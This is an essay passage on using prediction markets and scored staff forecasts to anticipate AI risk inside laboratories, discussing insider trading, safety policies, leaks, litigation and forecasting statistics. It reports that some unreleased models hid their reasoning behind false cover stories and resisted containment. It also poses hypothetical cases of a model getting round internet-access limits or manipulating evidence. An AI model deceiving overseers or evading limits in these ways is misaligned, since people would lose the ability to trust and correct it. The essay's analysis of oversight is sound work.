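Employees who bet on inside information risk criminal charges as well as their jobs. In May, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer based in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The CFTC also filed a civil complaint. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), Spagnuolo bet on which celebrities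 would top Google's annual list of popular searches. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) notes that the case extends the authorities' approach from government secrets to company secrets. Those would presumably include an unannounced model's release date or test scores.

The exchanges have been less consistent about insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* complains that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information and argued that their bets made prices more informative. But Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that Polymarket declared in April that insider trading had "no place" on its site. Kalshi lists who may not trade in each market. Its contract on Tesla's production, for example, bars anyone with confidential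 information about Tesla's output.

As with war contracts, barring insiders removes some of the best-informed traders. An engineer who knows that a new model has failed a safety test could make a market on AI accidents much more accurate. But the engineer would risk being fired for trading, and the public would learn only that someone had bought "yes", not why.

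## Forecasting AI risk inside laboratories and governments

An engineer who isn't allowed to bet on a failed safety test can still warn an employer about it. AI companies and the agencies that oversee them could ask such engineers for forecasts every few months and score them for accuracy. No company or agency is known to have published a scored record of its own staff's forecasts of AI risk.

### What exists today

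Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets where staff bet fake money. Staff can bet, for example, on when a team will finish a project, according to The Deep View, a technology newsletter that credits the news site The Information. Google's market is presumably Gleangen. Neither company seems to have said whether staff can bet on safety questions, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced a market.

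Anthropic's safety rules do depend on forecasts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Another is the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If AI systems normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, twice that rate means about an 81-fold increase, and someone at the company has to decide whether to expect it.

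Anthropic also publishes assessments of the danger from its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main risk ratings in words. For example, it rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning that a model has harmful goals in most situations and nobody has noticed, as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Nobody can score such phrases for accuracy, and intelligence analysts who read the same report sometimes came away with probabilities 50 percentage points apart. GovAI, a research institute in Oxford, welcomes the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

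The closest thing to a forecast with a known result is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, its own method for finding ways past its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such gaps. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success and declared the goal met on 6 October. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.16 if "moderate" meant 60%, or 0.04 if it meant 80%. Anthropic both controlled and graded the outcome, so this is little evidence that it can forecast dangers. But the goal had a date and a test, and needed only a numerical probability and an outside judge to be a proper forecast.

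OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, so their staff must judge how close the next model will come to those capabilities. Neither company is known to publish scored forecasts of this.

Governments have asked crowds of forecasters some questions about AI, including joint questions that American and British forecasters answered in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are better known for testing models. Tests measure what a model can do now, but officials planning next year's rules need to know what later models will do. Neither agency is known to publish scored forecasts, though either may make them privately.

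### What staff know and leaders may not

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes the kind of knowledge a forecast might collect. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" for it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

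When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over the dangers of AI, two current employees publicly supported some of Coxon's claims (Fortune, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

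Resignations and leaks are poor evidence of what staff think. The people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of them or half. Hubinger's figure can't be scored, because nobody would be left to score it if the event happened. If a company asked all its safety staff to forecast the next three months, it would learn how common the worry is and, before long, whether the worried people tend to be right.

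The case for forecasting AI risk internally is weaker if leaders already know about the risk. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company also told them its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An executive who believes this and continues because of competition will not change course over another alarming forecast.

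Staff forecasts would probably help more with specific questions, such as which safeguard will fail first. They can't settle what counts as safe, because two engineers may agree that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious damage and still disagree about whether to release it.

### A quarter's questions

Suppose a laboratory asks 50 people who work with its unreleased models to answer 20 questions every quarter. At five minutes a question, that takes them about 83 hours in total each quarter. The table gives four invented examples of such questions.

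| Question for January to March | Who settles it | What a high forecast leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitors confirm that a model got round a limit on its internet access? | An outside evaluator who can read the incident log | Tighter limits before more staff use the model |
| Will outside testers get weapon-making instructions past the filters within 30 days of release? | The testers | A longer test before release |
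| Will the next model complete 80% of a fixed set of research engineering tasks? | The team that runs the test, with an outside check | Earlier work on protecting the model from theft |
| Will the security team find that staff copied part of a model without permission? | An outside auditor | Fewer people with access |

The short deadline follows advice from Schwarz and Taylor, who suggest that companies ask about next quarter before next year, because people improve faster when they see results. Schwarz dismisses questions on which good forecasters all agree, but a laboratory should keep some of those, because a manager needs to know if all 50 people put the chance of a filter failure at 60%.

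Suppose that the safety staff give an average of 30% on each question and the managers give 10%. Six of the 20 events happen. The staff's Brier score is 0.21 and the managers' is 0.25. Although the scores are close, the result is about 22 times more likely if the true chance of each event was 30% than if it was 10%. After one quarter, the company would have a good reason to listen to its safety staff about incidents like these.

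### How many questions it takes

Rarer events need far more patience. Suppose the true chance is p and a forecaster keeps saying q. Each question then adds, on average, this much evidence against the forecaster:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Odds of 20 to 1 mean that the results are 20 times more likely under p than under q, which requires the total to reach ln 20, or about 3. If the true risk is 5% and the forecast is 10%, each question adds 0.0167 on average, so it takes about 180 questions. In a typical run, nine events happen when the forecaster expected 18. If 12 happened by chance, the odds would be only about 2 to 1.

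The table applies the formula to forecasts that are all twice as high as they should be.

| True chance | Forecast | Questions needed | Time at 20 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 23 | Just over one quarter |
| 5% | 10% | 180 | Two and a quarter years |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,700 | About 120 years |

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but most of a laboratory's questions would concern the same two or three models, and one bad training run could cause several incidents at once. If 20 questions provide only as much information as five independent ones, the 5% case takes nine years.

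Frequent minor incidents can therefore show within a year or two who forecasts well, which disasters can't. A record on minor incidents is better evidence of forecasting skill than a job title, but someone who predicts filter failures well may still be wrong about catastrophes, just as superforecasters with excellent records on world politics underestimated AI progress.

### Share prices and leaks

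Varian's problem at Google was that prices in an internal prediction market can turn staff into insiders. Anthropic, which went public in the autumn of 2026, now has the same problem, because a forecast that its next model will probably fail a safety test could move its share price.

Employees can also use what they learn to bet elsewhere. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that the prearranged plans insiders use to sell shares legally do not cover prediction markets. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 betting on the release date of an OpenAI model, according to The Information. The bettors may have been lucky, and The Deep View doubts that anyone at OpenAI would risk a job for a few thousand dollars.

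Other bets could be more tempting. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports that on 10 October 2026 Polymarket traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training that month. An employee who had seen an internal forecast of 5% could have bought "no" for 60 cents and expected 95 cents back, an expected gain of 58% in three weeks.

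A private scored survey would solve most of this if the combined figure went only to two or three officials who already face trading restrictions. It would also have suited Google's secret deals. Forecasters couldn't learn from each other's estimates, which is a loss because teams that shared their reasoning did best in the intelligence agencies' tournament. But people who already work together on a secret project could still discuss it before answering.

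### Managers and other people who can change the result

Todd Proebsting, who ran Microsoft's first prediction markets, found that middle managers resisted them but senior managers did not, according to a blogger's conference notes (Bayesian Investor, *Prediction Markets Summit*, 2005). The middle managers resisted because the markets were likely to expose their failings. In an AI laboratory, senior managers might resist too, because a forecast that a model will escape its limits casts doubt on their decision to release it.

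The company could reduce the embarrassment by sending forecasts to people who don't run the projects. Anthropic has a suitable body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also promised the trust regular briefings, which could include staff forecasts. Executives would still hear about bad forecasts, but they could not cancel the exercise without the trust noticing.

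Some forecasters can also influence the outcome. A security engineer who forecast a breach could, in theory, leave a system vulnerable. Proebsting said that American sweepstakes law, which exists partly to stop people from winning contests they control, had made Microsoft's markets harder to run. Small prizes, like Prophit's raffle tickets, would give people little reason to manipulate outcomes, and the company could bar them from forecasting outcomes they personally decide.

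A more likely problem is that managers will change how they count incidents or when they run tests. A team under pressure could record an incident as a "test artefact", or put off a test until after the forecast period. Public forecasters already consider whether a company will publish a score. Epoch AI found that many people had underestimated AI's scores on the hacking test Cybench partly because they thought laboratories would avoid reporting high ones. A laboratory can avoid this problem by promising to run each test on a set date and letting an outsider see the result.

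Vague wording can also cause disputes. One of Proebsting's markets predicted a product's ship date much better than the manager did. But the rules did not cover changes to the product, so the price swung when traders realised that the team might cut features to meet the deadline. AI laboratories would often have this problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that, to improve security, the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model. Whether such a delay counts as a "pause in AI training" depends on the question's wording.

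### Forecasts in court

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

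Internal forecasts would give such plaintiffs better evidence. A chief executive's general warning is easy to explain away, but a record that staff gave a particular failure a 30% chance two weeks before it happened would show that the company knew of the risk. Company lawyers will therefore tend to advise against collecting forecasts at all.

Deleting old forecasts is risky, since American courts can punish a company that destroys evidence relevant to a lawsuit. A company is better protected if it records what it did about each forecast. That record helps managers in court if they saw a 30% risk and added a safeguard, and it hurts them, as it probably should, if they did nothing.

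Legislators could also protect forecasts made under an approved safety programme. There is a precedent in American aviation, where pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional mistakes. Protecting forecasts would deprive people who suffer harm of evidence, so a legislature might protect only those that the company also shares with a regulator.

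Having no forecasts doesn't protect a company in court, because Hubinger's estimate is already public and lawyers can question employees under oath about what they expected. A record of scored forecasts would at least show how often the pessimists had been wrong.

### Forecasts with no decision attached

Companies dropped many accurate markets because nobody needed the forecasts. A laboratory could avoid this by deciding in advance what it will do at each forecast level, as in the last column of the table of questions. Anthropic's policy would be a natural place for such rules, because Anthropic admits there that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. People will have to use their judgement, and a scored record of their forecasts would show whose judgement deserves the most weight.

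Fixed rules for acting on forecasts can lead people to exaggerate. Suppose the company automatically delays a release if the average forecast of a filter failure passes 30%. An employee who thinks the chance is 10% but opposes the release could say 31%, or 100%. Saying 31% worsens the employee's expected Brier score on that question by only 0.044, the square of the 21-point exaggeration, which is a small penalty if it helps stop something they think is dangerous. Using the median instead of the average would help, because a few extreme answers hardly move it. The company could also have a high forecast trigger a review instead of an automatic delay, although managers can ignore a review more easily.

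A forecast that leads the company to fix its filters will look wrong afterwards, as Prophit's forecast of the late hire did. To check the forecast, the company could keep a copy of the unfixed version and let testers attack it in a closed environment. It would then be able to score its staff fairly and learn whether the delay had been worth it.

### Markets and the alternatives

| Method | What it does well | Where it falls short |
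|---|---|---|
| Internal market | Updates constantly and rewards people who correct it | Shows the price to everyone and needs many traders |
| Scored individual forecasts | Keeps answers private and shows who is reliable | Needs someone to write and settle questions for years |
| Anonymous survey | Takes a day and can ask whether a release is right | Gives no way to tell informed answers from loud ones |
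| Embedded outside evaluators | Can inspect records and publish findings | Involves few people, who mostly judge current models |
| AI forecasters | Answer hundreds of questions cheaply | May be judging models much like themselves |

Sceptics of internal markets have the better argument. Markets work best when hundreds of people can trade openly, which isn't possible for questions about unreleased models. In the experiments on world events, scored individual forecasts did about as well as trading once researchers gave more weight to people with good records. Nobody has run that comparison inside an AI laboratory, but a laboratory would need a strong reason to choose a market, which would also leak more information.

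Michael Story's objection is harder to answer. He argues that questions with clear answers are seldom the ones leaders care about. An executive wants to know whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the survey can only give the probability that a monitor will log a breach by March. Public forecasts about AI have also been poor. Staff can see the test results, so they should do better at forecasting incidents in the next quarter, but that is a guess until a laboratory tries it.

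Anonymous surveys suit questions that no event can settle. A company could ask all its researchers whether they would release the current model, and publish the percentages. This would give readers a figure instead of the "many employees" of a news report. However, respondents can exaggerate without penalty. A third party could give each person a permanent code number, as HP did with its traders, so that the company could compare survey answers with forecasting records without learning names. Code numbers would not hide identities in a team of four, so the third party should report only on larger groups.

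Outside evaluators would be most useful for settling the questions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like its own employees have. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which it can remove confidential information and request delays. These evaluators can check whether an incident happened, which would answer GovAI's complaint about relying on the company's own account. There are too few of them to replace staff forecasts, and staff may be careful about what they say to them.

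AI forecasters would have more information inside a laboratory than outside it. Anthropic plans to log all its important AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. A model with access to those logs could forecast next quarter's incidents, and the laboratory could score its forecasts alongside those of staff.

The problem is that the forecaster may come from the same family as the models it judges. Anthropic already includes a review by Claude in its Risk Report. In its policy, it also warns that once AI can automate research, analysts must consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence. A laboratory could get a second opinion from a rival's model, but it would have to show that model its incident records. This is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to test each other's systems, according to The Information's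 *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.
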